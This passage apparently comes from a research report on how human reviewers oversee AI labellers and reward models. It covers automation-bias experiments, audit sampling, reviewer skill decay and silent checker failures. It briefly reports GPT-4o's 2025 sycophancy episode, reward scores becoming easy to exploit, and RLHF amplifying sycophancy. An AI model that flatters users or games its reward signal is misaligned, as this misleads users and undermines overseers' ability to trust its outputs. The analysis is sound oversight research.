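Automation bias can lead reviewers to accept a label even when they examine it. The DeepMind raters, for example, did much worse on sentences where the AI's displayed verdict was wrong. Two larger experiments studied annotators whose whole job was to review suggested labels.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people in the United States ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a statement, such as that a company's emissions of a certain type in 2020 were 533, "according to the AI". Participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves, so they controlled which were wrong and in what way. Experts had already determined the correct figures.

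The experiment varied three things, which gave eight groups:

- Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, and the others only had to reject it.
- The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

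Beck and colleagues scored participants on only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. Someone who accepted every table would have scored 43%, and someone who rejected every table 57%. Participants averaged about 67%.

Two of the three changes had no effect. The researchers had expected three early errors to make people suspicious and three early correct figures to make them complacent, but both groups performed alike on the rest of the task. The researchers suggest that participants either arrived with firm beliefs about AI or judged each figure afresh. The bonus didn't improve accuracy, possibly because it was small and hard to win, or because people were already trying and the task was difficult. Offering the DeepMind raters an hour's pay had much the same result.

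Having to type in a correction changed people's behaviour, though in a less alarming way than the paper's abstract implies. As the abstract stresses, the requirement made people more likely to accept wrong figures. But it also made them less likely to reject correct ones, and overall accuracy was slightly higher with it, at 68% against 66%. Once the researchers adjusted for age, sex, attitudes and time spent, accuracy was the same. Whether the requirement does harm therefore depends on which mistake is worse. If an audit aims to find errors, extra work for every rejection is a bad idea.

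A labelling tool can avoid the imbalance by making agreement take as much effort as disagreement. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a system for evaluating AI applications in which reviewers see a first-pass AI judge's label before they decide, but must choose their own from the full list of options instead of approving or rejecting the suggestion. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling text in several languages, annotators saw the AI's labels only after making their own.

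The kind of error mattered most. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a simple slip, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those that came from the wrong row or column. But they caught only 31% of the errors that had to be spotted by applying the definitions in the instructions, even though a summary of the rules appeared on every screen. Another table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. A reviewer who checks whether an AI labeller applied a written principle properly is usually looking for the kind of error that participants caught 31% of the time.

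A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical half corrected the AI's figures more often. They accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct ones. Those who had not taken the survey, more than half of the sample, behaved like the more favourable half. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably hold favourable views of AI and so may be too lenient when they check its output themselves. However, the study could not assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways. Participants aged 35 or over missed fewer errors than younger ones, and people who spent longer on the task were more accurate after adjustment for other differences.

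The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't know how many of the accepted errors people would have made anyway. Also, more than half of the figures that counted were wrong. A real AI labeller would be right far more often, and Beck and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people rely more heavily on systems that have performed well. If so, reviewers of a good labeller would catch a smaller share of the errors than these participants did.

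### When there is no figure to look up

Many preference labels are matters of judgment. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied that kind of task with 410 annotators. The annotators read excerpts from small group conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. They chose any labels that applied from a list of 20, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" or "Family & Friends" as an influence on the speaker. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts.

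One group worked without help, and three others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. One of these three saw the labels under the words "Suggested tags", another saw them under "Suggested tags from AI", and the last saw them already highlighted in the form. The researchers then repeated parts of the experiment with Meta's Llama 3.1 and with conversations from Boston.

The suggestions had a very large effect. This is how many of GPT-4's suggested labels the annotators also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree:

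| Annotators who had to agree | Working without suggestions | Seeing GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Annotators who were told that the suggestions came from AI did not rate them as less helpful. Unanimous agreement was most common when the labels were highlighted in advance. Annotators resisted Llama's suggestions slightly more, adopting 65% of them by majority. The exit questions covered confidence and demographics but not attitudes to AI, so the experiment cannot show whether sceptics resisted more here as well.

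Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 without them, although an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain some of the increase. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as people working alone. A laboratory that relied on its reviewers' own accounts would probably have formed too favourable a view of the work.

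The suggestions also changed the overall results. By majority vote, unaided annotators labelled four of the 200 excerpts as showing speakers basing their decisions on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's list labelled 19. The experiment can't show which number is closer to the truth. Unaided annotators often disagreed with one another, and some of the extra labels may have been good ones that they had overlooked. *WhoSaidIt* reports a similar oversight in a different task, where human annotators missed an Italian remark that a dish did not look vegetarian and an AI caught it.

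### How a standard can disappear

Schroeder and colleagues then asked how well the AI would score if a developer treated each set of human labels as the correct answers. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the AI's labels that the reference set confirms with the share of the reference set's labels that the AI found. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided people and 0.79 against the majority labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's average likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4's labels were identical in both tests, so its score rose only because the human labels differed.

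The same thing could happen to a gold set if a laboratory builds it by having reviewers correct the AI labeller's output, which is cheaper than labelling from scratch. The labeller then scores well partly because its own suggestions shaped the answers. If it later develops a fault, the next version of the gold set may contain the same fault. *Project Kaleidoscope* decides which AI judges to rely on by checking them against labels that people produced while viewing an AI judge's suggestions. The independence of those labels depends heavily on how often reviewers disagree with the suggestions.

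Research projects often check AI labels in a similar way on a small scale. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), two of the researchers audited an AI annotator's labels on 150 papers. Their agreement with it, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was between 0.81 and 0.93, so they let it label the rest. This is reassuring if the two researchers judged each paper before seeing the AI's labels, but if they saw the labels first, the New York experiment suggests that the labels produced some of the agreement.

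### Bainbridge's impossible task

Bainbridge raised another problem, which would remain even if reviewers were alert and no suggestion swayed them. A computer that follows fully specified rules can decide faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply its criteria more exactly, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules. They can only judge at a higher level whether its decisions seem "acceptable". But if the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the job, it is unclear whose decision should count when the two disagree, and Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

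In the DeepMind study, the AI was right on about 92% of the sentences where it was confident, and the majority vote of human raters was right on about 82%. Suppose an audit covers 500 such sentences and the AI and the people make their mistakes independently. They would disagree on about 116 sentences, and the AI would be right on about 83 of those and the people on about 33. Always siding with the people would make the labels worse, and always siding with the AI would make the audit pointless.

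This calculation also shows that the task is not quite impossible, because 33 of the AI's roughly 40 errors in the 500 sentences would be among the disagreements. People can point to most of the AI's mistakes without being more accurate than it is, as long as they make different ones. They still need some way to settle the 116 disputes. If the people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both trust the same misleading web page, more of the errors will be hidden in the sentences they agree on.

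A laboratory can settle disputes over some kinds of label more easily than others. A reviewer who is worse than the AI on average can still prove it wrong by looking up whether a cited paper exists or running code to see whether it works. There is no similar check for whether an answer is condescending. A panel of experts can decide, but the laboratory then has to trust the panel over a labeller that may have been more consistent than any of the experts.

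Judging at a higher level can also work better than Bainbridge's phrase suggests. Bai and colleagues noticed their models' stock replies to hostile prompts without needing to be better than the AI labeller at individual comparisons. Such judgment works for faults that occur often enough to form a pattern.

Bainbridge suggested that when people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and criteria that they can follow, at a pace they can follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace the computer's steps to find the point of disagreement. An AI labeller can write out its reasons, but these may not show how it reached its label. Bai and colleagues found that a model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate.

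### What an audit of 500 labels can find

Even a perfect reviewer can only find errors that are in the sample. Suppose that one AI label in 1,000 has a particular fault, such as preferring an answer that cites a court case that does not exist. A dataset of 180,000 AI labels, about the size of the one Bai and colleagues used for harmlessness, would contain roughly 180 of them. The chance that a random audit of n labels includes at least one is

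1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

An audit of 500 labels would then have a 39% chance of including at least one error, so about six audits in ten would have none to find. For the 150 cases in the check of research ideas, the chance would be 14%.

Reviewers will also miss some of the faulty labels they read. If they recognise 60% of them, the chance that a label is both faulty and caught falls from 0.001 to 0.0006. The chance of catching at least one faulty label among 500 is then 1 − (1 − 0.0006)⁵⁰⁰, or 26%. Airport Scanner players found items of about this rarity only 27% of the time, and a reviewer who did no better would have a 13% chance of catching at least one.

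| Share of the faulty labels that reviewers recognise | Chance of catching at least one in an audit of 500 | Labels needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39% | about 3,000 |
| 60% | 26% | about 5,000 |
| 27% | 13% | about 11,100 |

Reviewing 5,000 labels is manageable. It would take one person about 67 hours at 48 seconds each, the average time that participants in *Bias in the Loop* spent on their later tables. Ten weekly audits of 500 would cover the same number, but the fault would probably have been feeding into training for weeks before anyone saw it. Raising reviewers' recognition rate from 60% to 100% increases a single audit's chance of catching the fault from 26% to 39%. Beyond that, only a larger or better-chosen sample can help.

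A reviewer who catches one faulty label may also miss the underlying fault. A single invented court case looks like an isolated slip, and most people would correct it and move on. A reviewer would probably need to catch at least two to see a pattern. If the reviewer recognises 60% of the faulty labels they see, the chance of catching two or more in an audit of 500 is only about 4%.

False alarms make the pattern even harder to see. If the same reviewers wrongly flag 2% of sound labels, an audit of 500 will produce about ten false alarms and, on average, 0.3 real catches of this fault. Somebody then has to decide which flagged labels are real errors. Checking for an invented court case takes a few minutes with a legal database, but when a label depends on a subtle preference, the person deciding may be no more accurate than the reviewers or the AI labeller.

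## How a better AI labeller can leave weaker human reviewers

The audit calculations treated the share of faulty labels that reviewers recognise as fixed, but a laboratory partly determines that share by deciding how much practice and training to pay for. In Gan and Gan's mathematical model of this decision, an organisation that foresees the loss of skill and pays for every missed error still chooses a lower level of reviewer skill after it gets a better automated checker.

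The effect sizes come from a simulation with invented parameters, and nobody has measured them in a labelling operation. The colonoscopy and pilot studies are at best consistent with the prediction, and they cannot show that this mechanism produced their results.

### How three kinds of evidence add up

An untrained reader of the medical answer that gives twice the correct maximum dose might feel that the figure looks high. A reviewer who has practised on medical answers knows that doses are often wrong and looks this one up. The AI labeller may also give the answer a low score. Gan and Gan treat the reader's impression, the reviewer's check and the AI's score as noisy measurements of whether the answer contains the error. Less noisy sources have more precision, and the precisions of independent sources add up.

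The total determines the sensitivity index d′:

d′² = baseline evidence + reviewers' skill + AI labeller

Every term is in units of d′², so a labeller that would reach a d′ of 2 on its own adds 4 to the total. The baseline term is what people can see without special training, and the skill term is what practice and training add.

The chance of catching an error also depends on how many false alarms the laboratory tolerates, since a reviewer who flagged everything would catch every error. At a false-alarm rate of 5%,

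detection rate = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

where Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, the baseline is 0.25, skill is 2.46 and the checker adds 6.25. The total is 8.96, which gives a d′ of 2.99 and a detection rate of 91.1%. Without the checker the total is 2.71, d′ falls to 1.65 and people catch 50.0% of the errors.

### Why skill buys less beside a good checker

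Suppose a round of training would raise reviewers' skill from 2 to 3. The formula gives these detection rates for people working alone and beside each of the three checkers in the simulation:

| Checker | Checker's own d′² | Detection at skill 2 | Detection at skill 3 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12 |
| Least informative | 2.25 | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 |
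| Intermediate | 6.25 | 89.8% | 92.5% | 2.7 |
| Most informative | 16 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 |

The training costs the same in every row. The best checker leaves hardly any errors for better reviewers to find, so almost all the benefit of training comes during failures. An organisation that weighs costs against benefits will therefore buy less training.

Under a strict limit on false alarms, this effect can reverse. If reviewers may wrongly flag only 1% of sound cases, weak evidence almost never justifies a flag, and each addition to it can raise detection by more than the last. Raising d′² from 1 to 2 lifts detection from 9.2% to 18.1%, and raising it to 3 lifts detection to 27.6%, a slightly larger gain. In the range where gains are increasing, a better checker makes skill more valuable. Gan and Gan show that this range exists only when the false-alarm limit is below about 2.3%, and that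 detection within it is always below 50%. Therefore, a checker that catches at least half of the errors when combined with only the baseline evidence reduces the investment in skill under any false-alarm limit.

Some tools also make expertise more useful, for example by finding a source that only an experienced reader can interpret. The formula omits this effect, but a laboratory could test for it by measuring whether the AI labeller increases d′² more for better reviewers than for weaker ones.

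### Three organisations in a simulation

Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in their checker. In each period, 15% of the reviewers' skill disappears and the organisation decides how much to replace. It can train people or let them do some routine work by hand, which costs more because the AI would do it faster. The checker is out of action in 20% of periods, and failures last about eight periods on average. Each organisation minimises the cost of practice and training plus the expected harm from all missed errors, including those missed during failures.

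These are the simulated results after a long spell without a failure:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill | Detection while working | Detection when it fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

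With the best checker, the organisation stops routine practice and keeps only a little training. Its reviewers then catch 21.5% of errors when the checker fails, not far above the 12.6% that people with no task-specific training would catch. The organisation notices the failure immediately and starts rebuilding, so most of the gap closes within ten periods.

The best checker is still worth buying on average. Over a long simulated history, an organisation using it misses 8.8% of all errors, compared with 15.0% for one using the least informative checker. During failures, however, the organisation with the best checker misses more errors, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Requiring reviewers to catch at least half of the errors during any failure adds about 15% to costs with the best checker and nothing with the other two, because organisations using those already have skilled enough reviewers.

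A laboratory may have less reason than these organisations to invest in reviewers' skill, because users bear part of the harm when a model learns from bad labels. Gan and Gan also simulated an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm. With the intermediate checker, its reviewers' skill is 0.57 instead of 2.46, and they catch 23% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 50%.

### If skill matters only when the AI fails

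Other economists have reached a different conclusion about better AI. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, analysed a firm whose AI outperforms its workers whenever it functions. They distinguish capability, which is how good the AI's output is when it works, from reliability, which is how often it works. If the firm leaves the work to the AI and people step in only after a failure, then

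expected output = (1 − π) × AI capability + π × worker's skill

where π is the probability of failure. Suppose the AI fails 10% of the time. Raising a worker's skill from 70% to 80% of tasks done correctly adds one percentage point to expected output, whether the AI gets 90% or 99% right when it works. If the AI fails only 5% of the time, the same improvement adds half a point. So for a firm whose workers can't leave, greater capability doesn't change how much skill it wants to preserve, but greater reliability lowers it.

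Reliability also makes skill harder to preserve. Singh and colleagues assume that workers lose skill when the AI does the work, and that those who stay involved learn partly from handling failures. The involvement needed to stop skill from falling is

γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

where γ is the rate of loss and φ the rate of learning. With their illustrative values of 0.3 and 0.5, about 86% of the work has to pass through the worker if the AI fails 10% of the time, and about 98% if it fails 1% of the time. This is Bainbridge's central irony in a formula, though it depends on an assumption about how people learn that no one has tested on reviewers.

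Their result changes when workers can move to a rival firm with the same pay. Firms then attract people by offering jobs that build skill, and a more capable AI increases workers' involvement because the model assumes they have more to learn from it. It is unclear whether AI laboratories compete for reviewers in this way.

The disagreement about capability stems from different assumptions about whether people add any information while the AI is working. Gan and Gan assume that they do, so a better checker can take over part of the reviewers' job. That fits an auditor, who can point out confident AI labels that are wrong. Singh and colleagues' model is closer to a pipeline in which people only handle cases the AI defers. A laboratory that uses people in both ways could train them enough to handle deferred cases but not enough to audit.

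### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation can promise to retrain its reviewers if the checker fails, but people make decisions before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan work through a case in which reviewers need a skill of 1 to meet the detection target, lose 10% of their skill per period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure begins. They have to cover the current period and the next three with what they already know:

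| Starting skill | Failure begins | One period later | Two periods later | Three periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| 1.372 | 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

The starting skill must be 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372. In general, the starting skill must equal the required skill divided by q^(L − 1), where q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before new training helps. With a lag of eight periods, it would be about 2.1.

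Under the detection formula, catching 90% of errors without the checker, at a 5% false-alarm rate, requires a d′ of about 2.93. That means a skill of 8.31 above the baseline, more than three times what the organisation with the intermediate checker has. If the same loss rate and training lag applied, the organisation would need about 11.4 when the failure began.

Training already under way reduces the reserve of skill needed at the start. In the simple example, new skill worth 0.1 arriving each period would exactly replace the loss, so a starting skill of 1 would be enough. Staff turnover increases the reserve needed, because skill is also lost when trained reviewers leave. The 10% loss and the four periods are hypothetical, and a laboratory would have to measure its own. A single test may not reveal the loss, since Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 sound cases are too few to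 detect a one-period decline of the size in their simulation.

Organisations can also manage with less skilled reviewers. During a failure, the organisation with the best checker could accept false alarms on 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, which would raise detection from 21.5% to 50.6%. A laboratory could also stop using the AI labeller on the affected kind of case until people had checked it, but only if the laboratory knew the labeller had failed.

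### What counts as a failure in post-training

In the simulation, the checker either works or provides no evidence at all. An AI labeller rarely stops, and if it did, people would notice the missing labels. More likely, it would keep producing labels that no longer provide much evidence about a particular kind of answer.

This can happen when a laboratory extends training to a new domain. A labeller that recognises wrong doses may know little about dangerous wiring advice, and its stated confidence may also be misleading. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), researchers had documented overconfidence in AI judges but had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task would still work on another. If routing relies on a confidence threshold chosen for medical answers, too many wiring answers may never reach people. The reviewers may be new to the domain as well. Gan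 and Gan point out that tests of unaided reviewers should use the cases they would face in an interruption, so good scores on familiar cases may overstate the reserve.

A new generation of models can cause a similar failure, because the AI labeller or reward model may have learned from weaker models' answers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) studies how this change affects AI judges by separating older answer-writing models, which scored 34–43% on the academic knowledge test MMLU-Pro, from newer ones, which scored 56–69%. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes how a reward model trained on earlier preferences can become inaccurate even within one training run, as the language model's answers change.

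Replacing the AI labeller with a newer version does not reliably fix this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares successive versions of several AI judges. Moving from a very small version of Qwen3 to a larger one raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a benchmark that compares AI judgments with human preferences. But successive releases of MiniMax differed by at most 2.2 percentage points and showed no reliable improvement. A different judge also came first on each of the three datasets. An upgrade could therefore appear to make no difference overall and still make the labels worse for some kinds of answer.

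Someone may also discover that the labeller has always had a bias, such as a preference for long answers. Reviewers then lose something they had wrongly treated as evidence.

### Why a silent failure is likelier and worse

Gan and Gan's model assumes the organisation knows when the checker fails, so rebuilding starts immediately. If nobody notices the failure, rebuilding doesn't start, and reviewers keep counting the checker's approval as evidence. Gan and Gan didn't model this case, but the formula can be extended to it by supposing that the checker treats every faulty case as sound while reviewers give its score the same weight as before.

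| Checker | Detection when people know it has failed | Detection when nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 75.0% | 62% |
| Intermediate | 50.0% | 23% |
| Most informative | 21.5% | 7% |

Random flagging at the same false-alarm rate would catch 5%, so reviewers who trusted the best checker would be almost no use against this error. They would not improve after ten periods.

The simulated organisations are especially vulnerable to unnoticed failures because their failures tend to last. Gan and Gan compared these with failures that were just as frequent overall but occurred independently in each period. With independent failures, the benefit of a first unit of skill was 2.46 whether or not the checker was working. With long-lasting failures, it was 1.98 while the checker worked and 4.38 during a failure. Long-lasting failures therefore give organisations less reason to build skill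 in advance and more reason to rebuild it after a failure begins, which they can do only if they notice the failure.

There is some evidence that silent failures are common. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, collected public incidents involving AI systems and counted a failure as silent if people discovered it only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. By that standard, 53% of the 36 verifiable incidents were silent. One independent researcher assembled this small collection from deployed systems, not labelling pipelines, and it can't include failures that no one has discovered.

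Bajaj also describes a one-line mistake in TRL, a widely used code library for training language models, which corrupted the calculation used to adjust the model. The usual measure of training error still fell, and the model seemed to improve on its evaluations. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with the published specification for another model, DeepSeek-V3. Taking more of the same measurements would not have revealed it, because they all looked normal.

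OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which people did notice something wrong. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but none of the pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy.

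Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because the results from users were positive, then began withdrawing it three days later. The faulty signal came from user ratings rather than an AI labeller, but the measurements similarly gave no sign that they were wrong. The testers' unaided judgment was the best warning available before release, although some of them were more worried about tone and style and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Less practised testers might not have noticed that the model felt off.

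### When people and AI make the same mistakes

Precision adds up only if the sources are independent. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) explain in *JABER* how agreement can mislead when they aren't. For example, an AI labeller may prefer an answer because it is longer, and two more judges with the same weakness may confirm the choice. A system that treats the three judgments as independent becomes more confident each time, even if the label is wrong. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, Yang and colleagues found that follow-up AI judgments supported the original choice in 68.8% of cases where it was right and 68.5% where it was wrong, so agreement was almost no evidence that a choice was right.

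One of their tests used the false claim that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The starting label correctly rejected the claim. The researchers gave two AI checks the same background note, which wrongly put publication a day later, and both checks then supported the claim. Another model, which searched for evidence without seeing the note, restored the correct label.

A laboratory might hope to use a second AI system as its reserve instead of people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges assessed about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, which independent judges would have done less than once. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, r, into a number of independent votes:

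independent votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.18.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that errors were less correlated between three-person panels and an AI model (0.41) than between two AI models (0.60). By the same formula, a panel and a model together count as about 1.4 independent votes, and two models as about 1.25. The panels and the AI were about equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%, but always picking the correct answer when either had it would have given 78–79% accuracy.

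This supports Gan and Gan's assumption that people add information while the AI works, but not their assumption that all of it is new. Gan and Gan's detection rates with a working checker are therefore probably too high. Reviewers' judgements may also overlap more with the AI's if they learn their standards from its suggestions, as the annotators of the New York conversations seem to have done. Such reviewers would be a poor safeguard against the labeller's biases, even if they were in constant practice.

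### Errors that follow the labeller's weak points

Gan and Gan assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working, and that the kinds of errors don't depend on what the checker can detect. Post-training breaks both assumptions. If the AI labeller overrates confident answers with invented citations, training makes such answers more common, even if the model doesn't intend this.

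As training continues, the model's answers also move further from those the reward model learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that training may not produce the intended behaviour even with unlimited labels on the original kind of answer. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that reward scores can become easier to exploit, and recommends watching for answers that score unusually high but have little independent support.

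The simulated miss rates show roughly how much this matters. If errors are equally common at all times, the organisation with the best checker misses far fewer than the one with the least informative checker. But if both keep the skill they chose on that assumption, and errors become more than about 2.7 times as common during failures as at other times, the organisation with the best checker misses a larger share of all errors. A minimum detection rate is less vulnerable to this because it sets the share of errors that reviewers must catch during a failure, however many there are, but it covers only the kinds of error that the laboratory thought to specify.

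## How weaker human review changes the trained model

A reviewer's mistake can affect the trained model in three ways. The reviewer may mislabel a deferred case, and the reward model learns directly from that label. They may add a wrong entry to the gold set used to instruct and test the AI labeller. Or they may fail to notice that a written principle has a bad effect, so the AI labeller keeps applying it.

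The damage from reviewers' mistakes depends more on the kind of mistake than on the number. Scattered errors mostly average out in training, but the reward model learns an error that many reviewers make in the same way. Small errors in a reward have changed models' behaviour in documented cases. Those cases did not involve reviewers who had lost skill, so it remains an inference that such a loss would have the same effect.

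### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Suppose answer A gives the correct dose of a medicine and answer B gives twice that dose. Careful reviewers choose A with probability p. If they also flip their choice at random in a share ε of cases, the chance that a label favours A becomes

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

When reviewers flip a share ε of their labels, the share favouring A moves towards 50%, and its distance from 50% shrinks to (1 − 2ε) times what it was. A stays ahead as long as ε is below one half. For example, if 80% of labels would favour A without flips (p = 80%) and reviewers flip 20% of them, 68% still favour A. The reward model then gives A a lead of 0.75 points instead of 1.39. The laboratory can compensate with more data, but when the two answers are close, it would need about 2.8 times as many labels to rank them equally reliably.

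Suppose that some reviewers have stopped looking up doses and always choose the more confident answer, which is B. If a share q of the labels comes from them, the chance that a label favours A is (1 − q)p. With p at 80%, most labels favour B once q exceeds three-eighths. If careful reviewers would choose A only 60% of the time, the threshold falls to one-sixth. More labels from the same mix of reviewers would not help, because they would only reinforce the reward model's wrong ranking.

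A consistent mistake can also affect only a tiny share of the data. In a hypothetical dataset of 180,000 comparisons, the AI labeller has deferred 600 questions about doses. If the reward model learns about doses mainly from those 600, about 225 labels with the same mistake, or roughly one in 800 across the whole dataset, would reverse its preference.

Training then magnifies whatever order the reward model has learned. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised version of the process, in which the reward model has unlimited data and the algorithm strikes an exact balance between high scores and staying close to the original model. Under those assumptions,

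odds of A after training = odds of A before × e^(k × A's lead)

where k measures how hard the algorithm pushes for high scores. The table assumes that the model starts out writing both answers equally often and that k is 5, a value chosen for illustration. In the last row, five labels in eight come from reviewers who always take the confident answer.

| Reviewers | Labels favouring A | A's lead in points | Share of A after training |
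|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 1.39 | 99.9% |
| Flip 20% of labels at random | 68% | 0.75 | 97.7% |
| Often share the same mistake | 30% | −0.85 | 1.4% |

Real training is less exact than this, since it uses limited labels and limited computing power.

Random mistakes can still do harm when one quality competes with another. Suppose reviewers prefer a polished answer to a plain one 70% of the time, which is worth 0.85 points, while a correct dose is worth 1.39. If the two values add, a plain correct answer scores 0.54 higher than a polished wrong one. If reviewers carelessly flip a quarter of the labels that depend on the dose, a correct dose is worth only 0.62 points, and the polished wrong answer scores 0.23 higher, even though no reviewer favours wrong doses.

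*Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Wu and Aji in which people rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

### Why reviewers might make the same mistake

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suppose that a reviewer's preferences depend partly on their state at the time, such as their mood or attention, and that the reward model learns the average over all those states. If the states vary independently around normal, their effects act like random noise and average out. If a stressful job keeps reviewers in one unusual state for months, no amount of averaging removes the resulting shift in their preferences, even when the reviewers never influence one another.

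Shared working conditions can also correlate reviewers' errors, so 100 labels carry less information than 100 independent ones. The usual quality check compares reviewers with each other, so it won't reveal errors on which they agree.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but report no results. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from workers who moderate harmful content, with less about people who rank answers. Skill decay could plausibly follow the same pattern, because reviewers who work from the same queue and see the same AI suggestions would lose practice at the same things. This would be hard to check afterwards, since preference datasets often record when someone made a label but rarely their workload, breaks or earlier judgments.

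### How one gold label guides many AI labels

A mistake in a gold set can spread further than a mistake on a deferred case, because the AI labeller may imitate it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a pipeline where this could happen in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets and trained a family of reward models on the 26 million that survived curation. Fewer than 20 annotators did the full human verification, which covered fewer than 500,000 pairs.

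There were at least 52 training pairs for every pair that a person verified. The true ratio may be more than 200 to one, because the team reports producing 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

The early part of the pipeline runs in eight rounds:

1. The researchers train a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and test it on the gold set.
2. For each gold pair the reward model gets wrong, a program fetches eight similar pairs that nobody has checked. For a gold pair it gets right with 90% confidence, the program fetches only one.
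3. A group of language models labels the fetched pairs. Each prompt includes up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels, as examples to follow.

Suppose an annotator has marked the answer with the doubled dose as the better one. If the reward model correctly prefers the other answer, the program counts this as the reward model's mistake and fetches eight similar pairs. Because the wrong entry resembles all eight, it will probably be among the examples that show the language models how to label them. A wrong gold entry can therefore lead the program to fetch more pairs than a right one would.

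Liu and colleagues did not plant wrong labels to see how far they would spread, so the size of this effect is unknown. They did measure how closely different methods reproduced the gold labels:

| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

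With gold examples in the prompt, the language models matched the annotators' choices more often than people working without AI tools did. The pipeline is designed to do this, and it saves a lot of labour. But the measure counts a label as a match whether it is correct or copies an annotator's mistake.

Human labels also made a large difference to the final reward model. Liu and colleagues compared reward models after eight rounds on an early version of the data. The average benchmark score was 72.2 with uncurated data, 74.2 with data filtered by language models and a reward model without human examples, and 79.0 with data filtered under human guidance. If a small number of human labels can improve the score this much, a decline in their quality should matter too.

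Annotators had AI help in producing these gold labels. They saw an AI-written guideline for each pair and could consult search engines and chatbots, although the protocol forbade relying entirely on a chatbot. On objective questions, a language model often judged the answers before the annotator read them. This help made the labels more useful. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points under the full protocol. But automation bias could lead annotators to accept an AI tool's mistake, and later rounds would treat the resulting gold label as human judgment.

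### What Skywork's checks would catch

The last stage of the pipeline processes tens of millions of pairs without human annotation. One of its filters keeps a pair only if the label agrees with a reward model trained purely on the human-verified pairs, and also with either the AI labellers or the main reward model.

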